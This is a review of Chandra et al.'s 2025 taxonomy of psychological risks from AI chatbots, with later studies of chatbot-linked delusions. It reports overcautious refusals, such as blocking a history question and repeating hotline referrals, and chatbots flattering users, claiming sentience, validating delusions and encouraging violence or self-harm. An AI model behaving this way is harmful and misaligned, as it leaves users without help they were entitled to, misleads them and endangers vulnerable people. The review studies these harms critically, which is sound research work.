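# Chandra et al.'s taxonomy of psychological risks from AI conversational agents

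## How the study defined and collected psychological risks

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) classifies the psychological harm that conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Character.ai can cause. The researchers asked US adults with experience of mental health problems to describe a bad encounter with a chatbot, and collected 290 usable accounts, which they call scenarios. From these they developed a taxonomy of 19 AI behaviors, 21 psychological impacts on the user, and 15 user contexts, which are circumstances that shape the impact.

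Eleven people wrote the paper. Mohit Chandra, the lead author, and Munmun De Choudhury were at Georgia Tech, Suchismita Naik was at Purdue, and Ananya Bhattacharjee was at the University of Toronto. The other seven, including Jina Suh, worked for Microsoft, and Chandra, Naik and Bhattacharjee contributed as interns at Microsoft Research. Microsoft has its own chatbot, Copilot, but only ten of the 290 scenarios involved it. The team posted a first version in December 2024 and a final one in May 2025, and presented the work in Athens in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

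### The gap in earlier taxonomies

Several groups had already classified the risks of AI. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) identified 21 risks in six areas through workshops among DeepMind researchers and a literature review. They listed psychological harm as one effect of offensive language and excluded psychotherapy chatbots from their scope. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five types of harm. One type, interpersonal harm, has four sub-types, including "diminished health and well-being", which covers emotional harm. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) covered the ethical and social risks of AI assistants, with topics including users' well-being, safety and trust.

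Chandra and colleagues object that taxonomies of this sort start from published literature or established theory, so they will mostly contain harms that somebody has already documented and will lag behind as chatbots and their uses change. These taxonomies also give little detail about psychological harm when they treat it as one sub-category among many.

The objection about literature applies best to Shelby and colleagues, who concede that scholarship may fail to recognize many types of harm. It applies less well to Weidinger and colleagues, who held their workshops partly to identify risks that nobody had yet observed. But the participants were researchers at an AI company, and users might have named other risks, or the same ones sooner. One of the 2022 risks is that people rely too much on a system because it seems human. A table in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database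 of such classifications, labels this risk "anticipated", which in Weidinger's scheme means likely but not yet seen in language models. By the summer of 2024, people in the Chandra survey were describing over-reliance in their own lives.

### A risk in five components

Chandra et al. needed a definition of risk that they could turn into survey questions to collect comparable accounts. They started from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards body, which treats risk as a function of how likely a circumstance or event is and how much harm it would cause.

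Chandra and colleagues expanded NIST's definition of risk into five components. They split NIST's "circumstance or event" into the AI's behavior, which includes tone, word choice and even punctuation as well as content, and the context, which includes the user's background, health, intentions and surroundings. They narrowed harm to psychological harm, but defined it broadly enough to include damage to relationships and to a person's standing in a community. They kept likelihood and added temporality, the time over which an effect appears and lasts. For example, a rude answer may hurt immediately, while self-esteem may decline over months.

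Chandra and colleagues use "likelihood" slightly differently from NIST, which defines it as the chance that an event happens. They define it as the chance that harm follows, given the behavior and the context, or P(harm | behavior, context). Estimating how often chatbots hurt people requires both probabilities, because a reply that nearly always hurts people but almost never occurs may do less damage overall than a mildly hurtful one that occurs daily.

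The survey also asked about likelihood and temporality. For likelihood, participants estimated how often the chatbot behaves in a similar way, and how often the impact occurs to them and to the general population, on a scale from "rarely" (under 10% of occasions) to "almost every time" (90% or more). Participants probably could not know the answer for the general population, and the appendix table of scenario statistics contains none of these estimates. In the first version, Chandra and colleagues (2024) explain that they largely concentrate on context, behavior and impact because likelihood and temporality "can be highly idiosyncratic". The published discussion nonetheless presents temporality, severity and likelihood as additions to earlier taxonomies, which seems to overstate the work's contribution on likelihood. Of the five components, context, behavior and impact correspond to the three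 parts of the taxonomy, while likelihood and temporality remain mainly as survey questions.

### The survey, step by step

The survey ran from July to September 2024. To take part, people had to meet four conditions:

1. They had used an AI conversational agent before.
2. They had experienced a negative psychological impact from using one.
3. They identified themselves as having lived experience in mental health.
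4. They were at least 18, lived in the US and understood English.

"Lived experience" meant having had symptoms of a mental health condition, however mild, that required some form of support or treatment. Counseling, peer support and medication all counted. Participants judged for themselves whether they met this definition, and nobody checked for a diagnosis.

UserTesting, a platform where companies gather public feedback on products, supplied 268 of the 279 participants whose answers the authors analyzed (96%). The UserTesting participants received about $10. The authors also tried Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, but stopped early because most submissions there failed the screening conditions despite filters and explicit instructions. Prolific supplied eight participants, and links posted on the authors' Twitter and LinkedIn accounts and on four Reddit forums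 supplied three.

Participants first answered questions about themselves and their use of AI, then read definitions of the key terms. Next, they recalled the last time a chatbot had affected them badly and described it in their own words: the context, what the chatbot did or failed to do, the impact, and how long it lasted. Those who found this difficult could look at an example scenario. Participants could also attach screenshots or a copy of the conversation. They then answered a longer set of closed questions about the chatbot, the purpose of the conversation, behaviors and impacts (from preset lists, with room for additions), and severity, onset and duration. Finally, they said what they thought developers, users and regulators could do about such experiences.

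Each person could submit up to three scenarios, but few submitted more than one, perhaps because each scenario involved about 35 questions. In total, 283 people submitted 297 scenarios. The authors removed seven scenarios from four people because they were incomprehensible or did not describe a negative psychological experience, leaving 290 scenarios from 279 people.

Two of the authors read about a quarter of the responses and used open coding, a qualitative method in which researchers label passages with categories drawn from the text instead of a list fixed beforehand. Four authors then each refined a share of the categories, merging some and splitting others, and looked for examples to test the boundaries between them. All the authors discussed the result until they agreed, and later showed it to workshop participants for validation.

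Chandra and colleagues refined the categories using reflexive thematic analysis, the method Shelby and colleagues used on their literature. Researchers who use this method accept that their own standpoint affects what they see in the material, so Chandra and colleagues report no score for how often two coders working separately would have put the same account in the same category. The categories come from real accounts, but another team might well have grouped those accounts differently and ended up with 15 or 25 behaviors.

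Most of the scenarios involved general-purpose assistants, with ChatGPT in 70.3% and Google Gemini in 8.3%. Character.ai and Replika, where people often talk to a character or companion, together made up 24 scenarios, or about 8%. Over half the scenarios (55.9%) began with someone seeking advice, and nearly all involved text. About three quarters of the participants were under 36, only two were over 55, and about half used a chatbot every day.

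### How long the harm lasted and how severe it was

Participants felt the impact immediately in 83.1% of scenarios and after some time in 13.8%. In the rest, they were unsure. Forty scenarios (13.8%) had no lasting impact. The impact lasted a few days in 99 scenarios, a few weeks in 80, and more than a month in 71, or about a quarter. In 11 of those 71, it lasted more than a year.

The high share of immediate impacts may partly reflect the wording of the question. People asked about "the last time" a chatbot hurt them will tend to recall a specific reply and how it made them feel. Slow changes, such as a growing habit of asking the chatbot before thinking, are easier to miss because they don't happen at a single moment.

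The figures on how much longer the impacts would last deserve little weight. The authors asked this about impacts that still persisted, and offered a few more days, weeks or months as answers, with no option for an impact that was already over. The table has 250 answers to this question, the same as the number of scenarios with any lasting impact. Either all of those impacts were still going on or, more plausibly, people whose impact had ended picked an answer anyway.

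For severity, participants chose one of five statements about their daily life. The appendix to the final version has these counts:

| Effect on daily life | Scenarios | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| No noticeable impact | 15 | 5.2% |
| Barely noticeable impact | 126 | 43.4% |
| Interference with daily activities | 130 | 44.8% |
| Significant interference with daily activities | 18 | 6.2% |
| Unable to carry out daily activities | 1 | 0.3% |

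The experience interfered with daily life in 149 scenarios (51.4%), the total of the bottom three rows. The published text gives 51.04%, which leaves out the one person who was unable to carry on. The other 141 scenarios (48.6%) had a barely noticeable impact or none.

In their discussion, Chandra and colleagues write that in more than half of the responses the impact "was severe and interfered with participants' daily activity". The impact did interfere with daily activity, which is a substantial effect for a conversation with software, but "severe" is a stretch. In 130 of those 149 responses, participants chose the middle statement on the scale. Only 19 scenarios, 6.6% of the total, reached either of the two stronger levels, "significant" or worse. The typical scenario lay near the border between a barely noticeable impact and a moderate one.

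### What this sample can and cannot support

The survey included only people who had already said that a chatbot had harmed them, so the study cannot estimate how common such harm is among users. It defines risk as P(harm | behavior, context), but because it collected only cases in which harm had occurred, it observed something closer to P(behavior, context | harm). Calculating the first from the second would require knowing how common harm is among all users, and how common each combination of behavior and context is. Similarly, the share of scenarios that involved ChatGPT may reflect how many people used it more than how it behaved.

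Recalled accounts do not establish cause either. Many participants were already worried or unwell when they came to the chatbot, and some would have felt worse whatever it replied. In discussing severity, Chandra and colleagues quote a participant who reported existential dread and anxiety because AI can finish a piece of research almost instantly. The distress sounds real, but it seems to come more from the technology's existence than from anything a chatbot did in that conversation.

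The study included no minors and no one outside the US, and all but one of the scenarios took place in English. It therefore doesn't show how teenagers react to these systems, or how people react in countries where therapists are harder or easier to find.

Chandra et al. deliberately chose people with lived experience of mental health problems. They describe them as one type of "extreme user group", a term from design research for which they cite a 2014 study of people who keep detailed records of their own lives. They reason that people with unusually strong needs notice things that average users miss, and that people who have lived with mental health problems have expertise in psychological risk. This is a sensible choice for listing possible harms, because a harm needs to be reported only once to be considered. It is a poor basis for judging how the harms are distributed in the population,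 or which of them would also affect people without mental health problems. They acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that vignettes (short fictional stories assembled from the accounts) might look different if they drew on people without such conditions.

### A five-week study with a comparison group

Eight of the eleven authors also worked on another study, around the same time, that avoids some of these problems. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, followed 149 people for five weeks in July and August 2024. They assigned 89 to an active-use group, which used one of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day on personal matters such as stress, relationships or health. The other 60, the baseline group, used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers balanced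 the groups for gender, earlier AI use and self-reported mental health conditions, and recruited lonelier people in the hope of seeing a larger effect. Everyone answered the same questions six times.

To estimate the effect of active use, the authors subtracted the baseline group's average percentage change from start to finish from the active group's. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the chatbot rose by 60.77% in the active group and 27.78% in the baseline group, a difference of 32.99 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 63.66, p = 0.035). Without a baseline group, the effect would have looked nearly twice as large.

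The figure sounds dramatic because it is a relative change on a five-point scale, where a person who moves from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached, though 36 of the 89 active users agreed by the end. The interval is very wide, and attachment was one of 20 outcomes in the main comparison, for which the authors describe no correction for multiple testing. With such a correction, the result would probably no longer be significant, while the rise in perceived empathy (25.8 points, p < 0.001) still would be. The instructions may also have contributed, because one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot.

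Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference in dependence between active and baseline users (−0.72 points overall, interval −11.69 to 10.25). Their scale covers over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. At the end, 13 active users and nine baseline users had at least one symptom. This is some evidence against a large effect within five weeks, but the interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. One warning sign was that active users who had already used AI more than once a week showed a larger rise in withdrawal symptoms than lighter users in the same group, by about half a point on a four-point scale. Chandra and colleagues treat dependence as the potentially problematic outcome and say that attachment need not be harmful in itself.

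Five of the 89 active users agreed that AI use had made their mental health issues worse. One had talked to Gemini about depression. It gave generic answers, then repeatedly gave a suicide hotline number after the user had explained that they didn't need it, which left them frustrated and feeling worse about themselves. This account would fit easily among the 290 scenarios, but here the number of users asked is also known, although the sample was small and unusual.

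About a quarter of participants dropped out. If those who disliked their chatbot were quicker to leave, the rise in attachment is an overestimate. Participants also knew the researchers could read their conversations, which may have made them more guarded than they would be at home.

The study is also relevant to the choice of an extreme user group, because only a little over half of its participants reported a mental health condition. Across the active group, Chandra and colleagues found no significant evidence that active use changed perceptions of AI differently for people with a condition than for those without one. Differences did appear on particular products. For example, satisfaction rose much less among Pi users with a condition than among those without one, but this could easily be noise because only 22 people used Pi.

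## The 19 AI behaviors and 21 psychological impacts

The taxonomy's two longest lists cover what the chatbots did and how it affected their users. Chandra and colleagues sort the 19 AI behaviors into four groups, which separate faults in a reply's content from faults in its delivery.

| Group | AI behavior | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or inappropriate content | Harmful suggestion | Suggests something that could endanger the user or others |
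| | Inappropriate content | Produces sexual, violent, overly intimate or otherwise unsettling material |
| | Irrelevant, insufficient or incomplete information | Misses the point of the question or leaves out something important |
| | Misinformation | Gives false or inaccurate information |
| | Biased information | Presents a subject in a partial or prejudiced way |
| | Erasure | Removes, obscures or alters information, especially about the experiences of an identity group |
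| | Stereotyping or demeaning | Makes harmful generalizations, or makes the user feel demeaned |
| Manipulation and psychological control | Persuasive behavior | Pushes its own account so hard that users doubt their perceptions, memory or reality |
| | Over-accommodation | Agrees or flatters too much, at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism |
| | Over-confidence | Presents information with unwarranted certainty |
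| Violation of trust and safety | Inconsistent information or behavior | Contradicts itself within one reply or between replies |
| | Denial of service | Refuses or fails to answer, or to acknowledge a problem, often without explanation |
| | Access to private information | Asks for, obtains or shares data that should stay confidential |
| Inappropriate delivery | Disrespect | Uses language that seems rude, aggressive, argumentative or dismissive |
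| | Emotional insensitivity | Ignores or trivializes the user's feelings |
| | Excessive negativity | Gives the bad side of things too much weight |
| | Excessive positivity | Stays unrealistically cheerful and optimistic |
| | Machine-like response | Replies in a generic, impersonal way that feels cold |
| | Human-like response | Shows human-like characteristics or behavior |

The 21 psychological impacts fall into six groups.

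| Group | Psychological impact | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to AI | Disassociation from technology | Wants a break or some distance from AI |
| | Over-reliance | Depends increasingly on AI and loses confidence in managing without it |
| | Emotional attachment | Forms a strong bond with the chatbot and treats it as a companion |
| | Choosing AI over humans | Increasingly prefers AI to human contact |
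| | Erosion of trust | Loses confidence in the AI's reliability, accuracy or understanding |
| User behavior | Friction in human relationships | Communicates worse with other people or neglects them |
| | Reinforcement of false beliefs | Holds an existing misconception more firmly |
| | Social withdrawal | Loses interest in social activities through reliance on AI |
| | Physiological harm | Comes to harm through incorrect, biased or manipulative advice |
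| Negative emotions | Triggering past negative experiences | Feels distress that recalls an earlier trauma or bad experience |
| | Violated expectations | Feels disappointed, frustrated or anxious when the AI falls short |
| | Regret over technology use | Feels guilt, regret or helplessness after the AI fails to help |
| | Distress from interactions | Feels anger or sadness at disturbing or offensive material |
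| | Feeling unsupported | Feels sad, agitated or undervalued for lack of help or empathy |
| Identity and self-perception | Loss of individuality | Feels that the AI ignores their particular characteristics and needs |
| | Negative self-perception | Doubts their own worth or abilities |
| | Existential crisis | Questions their life, purpose or value to society |
| | Loss of agency | Feels less in control |
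| Psychological safety | Perceived intrusion | Feels that the AI has violated their personal space |
| | Feeling discriminated against | Feels marginalized or unfairly treated |
| Mental health | Exacerbation of mental health conditions | Finds that an ongoing condition, such as depression, gets worse |

A single account often involves several classes. One participant, P60, turned to a chatbot after a breakup and felt that "it was the only way I was being heard". The paper uses P60's account to illustrate emotional attachment, but the account also illustrates reinforcement of false beliefs, because the chatbot strengthened P60's misconceptions about relationships, which caused friction with other people.

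P43 asked for help with anxiety, and the chatbot refused and recommended a doctor. The behavior is denial of service. The paper classifies the impact as violated expectations, since P43 was frustrated that the chatbot wouldn't answer a simple question about medication. But P43 also said the refusal made the anxiety worse, which sounds more like exacerbation of a mental health condition.

The cases vary greatly in seriousness. P79, who had an eating disorder, received diet plans and calorie information that encouraged further restriction, and was harmed by following them. The paper uses this case to illustrate harmful suggestion and physiological harm. Its example of excessive positivity is P2, who was frustrated by a relentlessly cheerful reply about a problem in a friendship. The lists do not indicate that any of these classes is more dangerous than another.

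Chandra and colleagues publish no count for any class, only loose descriptions of how common they are. They call irrelevant or incomplete information one of the most common behaviors and emotional insensitivity one of the most reported, and they say "a few" participants objected to human-like replies. Participants also ticked behaviors and impacts on preset lists, so the team could presumably have published counts for at least those items.

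### What the open answers added

The preset lists contained 15 behaviors and 12 impacts. Comparing them with the final classes gives some idea of how much of the taxonomy came from participants' own words. The paper doesn't trace survey items to the taxonomy, so the matches below are based on the wording of the definitions, and some are approximate.

| | AI behaviors | Psychological impacts |
|---|---|---|
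| Kept, sometimes under a new name | Denial of service; excessive positivity; stereotyping or demeaning; sycophancy (over-accommodation); anthropomorphism (human-like response); NSFW content (inappropriate content); sharing confidential information (access to private information) | Reinforcement of false beliefs; erosion of trust; friction with human relationships; over-reliance; emotional attachment; discrimination; violated expectations; loss of individuality; loss of agency |
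| Split, merged or absorbed | Inaccurate or insufficient response (split in two); gaslighting and manipulation (persuasive behavior); offensive output and bullying (disrespect); lack of novelty (machine-like response); violence or threat (inappropriate content) | Exposure to toxic or sexual content (distress from interactions); arousal of negative emotions (now a whole group) |
| No class of its own | Lying or deception | Dehumanization |
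| New in the taxonomy | Harmful suggestion; biased information; erasure; over-confidence; inconsistent information; emotional insensitivity; excessive negativity | Disassociation from technology; choosing AI over humans; social withdrawal; physiological harm; triggering past experiences; regret; feeling unsupported; negative self-perception; existential crisis; perceived intrusion; exacerbation of mental health conditions |

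On this reading, 18 of the 40 classes are new, which is decent evidence that the researchers didn't simply reproduce their own categories. Dropping "lying" also seems right. A user can discover that a statement was false, which is all "misinformation" requires, but can't see whether there was any intent to deceive.

The free-text questions came before the lists, which helped, but after the definitions and the optional example scenario. The definition of psychological harm mentioned anxiety, depression, reduced self-esteem and social isolation. Three of the "new" impacts (exacerbation of mental health conditions, negative self-perception and social withdrawal) are close to that wording, so the definition may have influenced them. The definitions didn't suggest existential crisis, erasure or over-confidence, so these are better examples of what researchers can find with open questions. Some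 classes may also have come from the workshop participants, who commented on drafts.

In their discussion, Chandra and colleagues name erasure, denial of service and emotional insensitivity as understudied behaviors that the taxonomy brings out. Erasure and emotional insensitivity fit that description, but denial of service was already on their preset list.

### Where the classes overlap

P206 asked a chatbot how people had treated enslaved Black women in the past, and it flagged the question as abuse of the platform. P206 took this to mean that the system treated that history as less deserving of attention. The paper classifies the case as erasure, but denial of service fits just as well. A developer would want both labels, because denial of service suggests that the filter is too cautious in general, while erasure suggests checking whether it blocks some groups' history more than others'.

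"Persuasive behavior" is a misleading name because the definition requires the chatbot to make users doubt their own perceptions, memory or reality, which is close to gaslighting. Ordinary persuasion includes giving someone good reasons to change their mind. The definition also leaves out a chatbot that uses flattery to talk someone into something without making them doubt anything. It fits the case of P141, who heard noises at home. The chatbot suggested a link to their past schizophrenia, and they felt unable to trust their senses, even though a doctor had told them their case was mild. It fits poorly when applied to P197, who asked for life advice. The chatbot told them their goals were unrealistic, which is discouraging but could have been an honest opinion.

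The boundary of "physiological harm" is unclear for a different reason. Chandra and colleagues write in their limitations that the taxonomy doesn't address physical harm, yet P79's self-harm illustrates this class. Perhaps they mean to include bodily harm that results from a person's state of mind, such as disordered eating, and exclude other bodily harm, such as a burn from bad advice about chemicals. But the class definition covers harm from incorrect, biased or manipulative advice, without this distinction or any reference to the body.

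The taxonomy counts both human-like and machine-like replies as harmful behaviors. P153 felt as though they were talking to a friend, but afterwards felt uneasy and noticed an attachment forming. P231 wanted help with anxiety and found ChatGPT too "robotic" to be much use. P35 complained that a chatbot alternated between meaningful emotional support and robotic replies, which the paper classifies as inconsistent behavior. Different people wanted different things, so a developer can't use the list as a set of defects to remove. "Human-like response" is the hardest class to apply, because almost any fluent reply has some human-like characteristics and the definition sets no threshold.

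Several impacts also overlap. Emotional attachment, choosing AI over humans, social withdrawal and friction in relationships all involve spending less effort on other people, so two coders could easily classify the same account differently. Some definitions include a cause, such as erosion of trust, which is defined as a loss of confidence due to inconsistencies, inaccuracies or manipulation. If researchers used these classes to study which behaviors lead to which impacts, part of their answer would come from the definitions alone.

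### Testing the lists on chatbot-linked delusions

The survey closed in September 2024. During 2025, reports accumulated of people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. These cases are a useful test of the taxonomy's coverage because Chandra et al. could not have built it around them. Two studies from 2026 describe such cases in detail. Neither used the taxonomy to classify its material, so judging the fit again requires comparing definitions.

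*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that a support group, The Human Line Project, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). Among these 102 reports, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 50, and the most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious (47). Of all 185 reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a lost job. Four described a death by suicide.

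These figures come from people who chose to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts or checked diagnoses. They can't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbot caused them. The form also affected the answers. It had a direct question about isolation for relatives, and isolation appears in 84.4% of second-hand reports but 30.5% of first-hand ones.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Many of them came through the same support group, so the two studies may include some of the same people. The paper cites the Chandra taxonomy among the work it builds on, but its 28 codes were developed mainly by reading the logs. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. It agreed with the majority of human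 raters on 77.9% of the 560 judgments in a validation sample.

Averaged across users, more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. About 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. The sycophancy figure is hard to interpret because it includes restating a user's point and offering encouragement, which ordinary helpful replies also do. The study also had no comparison group. The sentience figure looks more reliable, because the model that labeled the messages matched the human majority on 19 of 20 sampled judgments about sentience claims, compared with 11 of 20 about grand significance.

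The most alarming result is that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of cases in which users expressed violent thoughts, though the paper gives the figure as 17% elsewhere. Neither figure is very reliable. Users sent only 82 such messages, and just two of the 19 users sent five or more. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten chatbot messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence.

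Much of this fits the existing classes. Flattery and validation belong under over-accommodation, and encouragement of violence or self-harm belongs under harmful suggestion. Isolation matches social withdrawal, relationship breakdown matches friction, and a growing conviction matches reinforcement of false beliefs. The taxonomy had a suitable class for sycophancy, over-accommodation, well before these studies, but its example is weak. P194's chatbot kept apologizing and giving entirely different answers to the same question, which is closer to inconsistency than to flattery. The taxonomy reasonably omits job loss because it covers psychological harm.

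Other findings don't fit the taxonomy well. It covers false beliefs only when they already exist, but some of these users seem to have acquired theirs during the conversations. One user in the study by Moore and colleagues came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, based on a chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who had been through such episodes and likewise describes "co-creation" with the AI.

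The single mental health class has the same limitation, because it covers only the worsening of an ongoing condition. Morrin and colleagues coded a suspected first episode of mental illness in 83 reports and a worsening of an existing illness in 21. The raters often disagreed about first episodes before a third rater decided (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.35), so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a new illness is a different outcome from the worsening of an existing one. Chandra and colleagues were unlikely to identify new illness as a class, because everyone they surveyed already had experience of mental health problems.

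A chatbot's claim to be conscious could be classified as a human-like response or as misinformation. Both categories fit, but the first also includes a friendly tone and the second also includes a wrong date. These claims appear often enough in the logs that they should probably have their own category.

The taxonomy's biggest omission is escalation over a long conversation. Its classes describe features of individual replies, but a series of replies can do harm even if each one looks fairly innocuous. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at a similar point. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages.

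A replay experiment gives stronger evidence that conversation length matters. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave language models excerpts from the same body of logs and scored their next replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The comparison is imperfect because only long conversations could supply that many messages. The experiment also suggests that some newer models behave better. On the standard excerpts, the rate of delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o, the model used in most of the original logs.

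Chandra and colleagues write in their discussion that unchecked rumination or validation of negative thoughts can develop into thoughts of self-harm, but their taxonomy has no class for this escalation. Their survey was also poorly suited to detecting it, since it admitted only people who recognized that a chatbot had harmed them. Someone in the middle of a delusion may think the conversations are going well. Morrin and colleagues found a loss of insight in 60.0% of the reports by relatives and others, but in only 22.1% of those by the affected people themselves.

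## User contexts and how they change the effect of a chatbot's behavior

User context can make a reply hurtful to one person and harmless to another. Chandra and colleagues sort the 15 contexts in their taxonomy into three groups of five.

| Group | User context | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Identity | Age, gender, role or cultural background, and the social norms around them |
| | Socioeconomic status | Financial means, such as insurance that covers therapy |
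| | Personal history | Medical history, trauma, past struggles and personal triggers |
| | Interpersonal relationships within the community | Ties to other people, or more often a lack of them |
| | Past experience with AI | How often the person has used AI, and how well they know its abilities and limits |
| Psychological | Psychological state | Current emotions and patterns of thought |
| | Personality traits | Characteristics such as neuroticism or openness |
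| | Mental health condition status | Underlying conditions such as anxiety, depression or PTSD |
| | Expectations | Beliefs about what AI can do, for example that it is impartial |
| | Autonomy / locus of control | How far the person believes that they control events in their life |
| Context of use | Environment | Place, time of day, privacy and the presence of other people |
| | Informational intent | Wants help with facts, work or study |
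| | Personal advice intent | Wants advice on legal, financial, medical or social matters, or emotional support |
| | Mental health advice intent | Wants immediate support in a crisis or help with a condition |
| | Companionship intent | Wants company, conversation or role-play |

Participant P230 complained that a repetitive chatbot "seemed to suggest professional therapy which I could not afford". This case illustrates the effect of socioeconomic status, since the same suggestion might have helped someone with good insurance. P36 asked a chatbot for help with alcohol abuse while going through withdrawal, and did so at night, which was a trigger for drinking. Chandra et al. use this case to illustrate the effect of environment. P8 only wanted help with a resume, but the chatbot left out key information, and P8's frustration led to a depressive episode with days of suicidal thoughts.

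A few of these classes, such as identity and mental health condition, could appear on a list of vulnerable groups, but most describe things everybody has, such as a mood, expectations and a reason for opening the chatbot, which change from one conversation to the next. P36 might have taken the same reply more calmly in the morning, when sober. A developer who looked only for members of vulnerable groups would treat a person with depression who wants a recipe the same as one who is in crisis.

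The boundary between contexts and impacts is sometimes unclear. P124 reported being "too addicted to using an AI agent for my school", feeling reliant on it and losing self-esteem. Chandra et al. classify this under the context of autonomy, but their list of impacts includes both over-reliance and negative self-perception. Reliance can be both, since a habit formed in earlier conversations is part of the context for later ones. The survey collected one account of one experience from each participant, which makes it hard to separate the two. The context "expectations" also overlaps with the impact "violated expectations", since users must have expectations before a chatbot can violate them.

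### The many-to-many claim

Chandra and colleagues argue that one behavior can lead to several impacts and that several behaviors can lead to the same impact. They add that context influences which impact follows.

Chandra et al. write that user contexts "mediate" the relationship between a chatbot's behavior and its psychological impact, but most of their examples describe moderators. In statistics, a mediator is a step between a cause and its effect, as when a rude reply lowers someone's mood and the low mood then makes them avoid their friends. A moderator is something already present that changes the size or kind of the effect. In the notation of their definition of risk, they claim that P(impact | behavior, context) changes with the context even when the behavior stays the same.

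The many-to-many part of the claim is almost certainly true, and the published accounts are enough to support it. Chandra et al. use P46's experience to illustrate both regret over using the technology and a worsening mental health condition, and P196's to illustrate both distress and a wish to take a break from AI. In each case, one person in one situation reported two impacts. The pattern would therefore exist even if context made no difference, so the part about context needs separate evidence.

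The survey was too small to cover most combinations of behavior, impact and context. The taxonomy allows 19 × 21 = 399 pairs of a behavior and an impact, and adding one of 15 contexts to each pair gives 5,985 combinations. The survey had 290 scenarios, which is less than one per pair. If each scenario had supplied one different combination, together they would have covered under 5% of the total.

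Real scenarios often involve several behaviors, impacts and contexts, so the true coverage was probably higher. But contexts also occur together, and 15 contexts that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. The paper has no table of the combinations found. To see how context changes a behavior's effect, a reader would need at least two accounts of the same behavior in different contexts, and preferably many more. The survey doesn't allow this comparison for mental health problems in general, because every participant had experience of them.

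Chandra et al. acknowledge that they did not observe every combination, and offer the taxonomy as a way to imagine the rest. This seems reasonable. A designer can take a chatbot's refusal, add a user who can't afford therapy, and think about what might go wrong. However, the taxonomy doesn't show which combinations are common, or even plausible.

### John, Leah, Jane and Raj

Chandra and colleagues wrote four vignettes to illustrate the role of context. The first two are meant to show one behavior, a harmful suggestion, leading to two different impacts.

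John has ADHD and has just argued with his younger sister. He asks a chatbot how to cool off, and it advises him to express his anger more directly without worrying too much about the consequences. He dismisses the advice but decides to be more cautious about using AI for emotional support. Chandra et al. label the impact "erosion of trust."

In one scenario, Leah is alone at midnight after months of stress and worry about her body. She asks a chatbot how to feel less stressed and take back control of her life. It suggests restricting her diet or exercising intensely for a few hours, the kind of habits she has been fighting, and she ends up lonelier than before. Chandra et al. label this physiological harm.

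In the other two vignettes, different behaviors lead to the same impact, loss of individuality. Jane is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks for help with cravings. The chatbot tells her to contact a hotline or a professional and repeats this when she rephrases the question, so she feels like just another case. Raj, who has schizophrenia and depression, hears noises at night and asks whether he is imagining them. He begins to doubt his senses after the chatbot replies that he is probably overthinking, then asks whether he left a window open.

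All four stories are fictional composites. The authors chose both the circumstances and the outcomes, so the stories can't provide independent evidence that the circumstances led to the outcomes.

The comparison between John and Leah would be weak even if both were real, because the chatbot gives them different advice. The taxonomy puts "express your anger" and "restrict your diet" in the same class, but the advice Leah gets may simply be worse. A fair comparison would give both of them the diet advice, which John might well have dismissed. They also differ in mood, personality, history, mental health and surroundings, so their stories can't separate the effects of these contexts.

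Leah's label doesn't fit her story either, because she never follows the advice and she feels despair and isolation. P79, who did follow such advice, would have been a better example. The commentary on Leah also quotes the chatbot as urging her to "toughen up", a phrase that does not appear in the story.

Jane and Raj share an impact partly because of how Chandra et al. labeled it. Loss of individuality describes Jane well, but Raj's main problem is that he no longer trusts his own perception. A different coder could have labeled Raj's impact as loss of agency or a worsening of his condition, and then he and Jane would not share an impact.

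The vignettes explain the claim clearly, and they are useful prompts for discussion. They do not test it.

### SIM-VAIL and the effect of context on replies

Two years after the survey, a much larger study systematically varied users' circumstances, though the users were simulated. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) introduced an automated test called SIM-VAIL. "VAIL" stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that seem supportive reinforce the processes behind a person's condition. For example, reassurance may briefly relieve someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) but can also strengthen the need to ask again.

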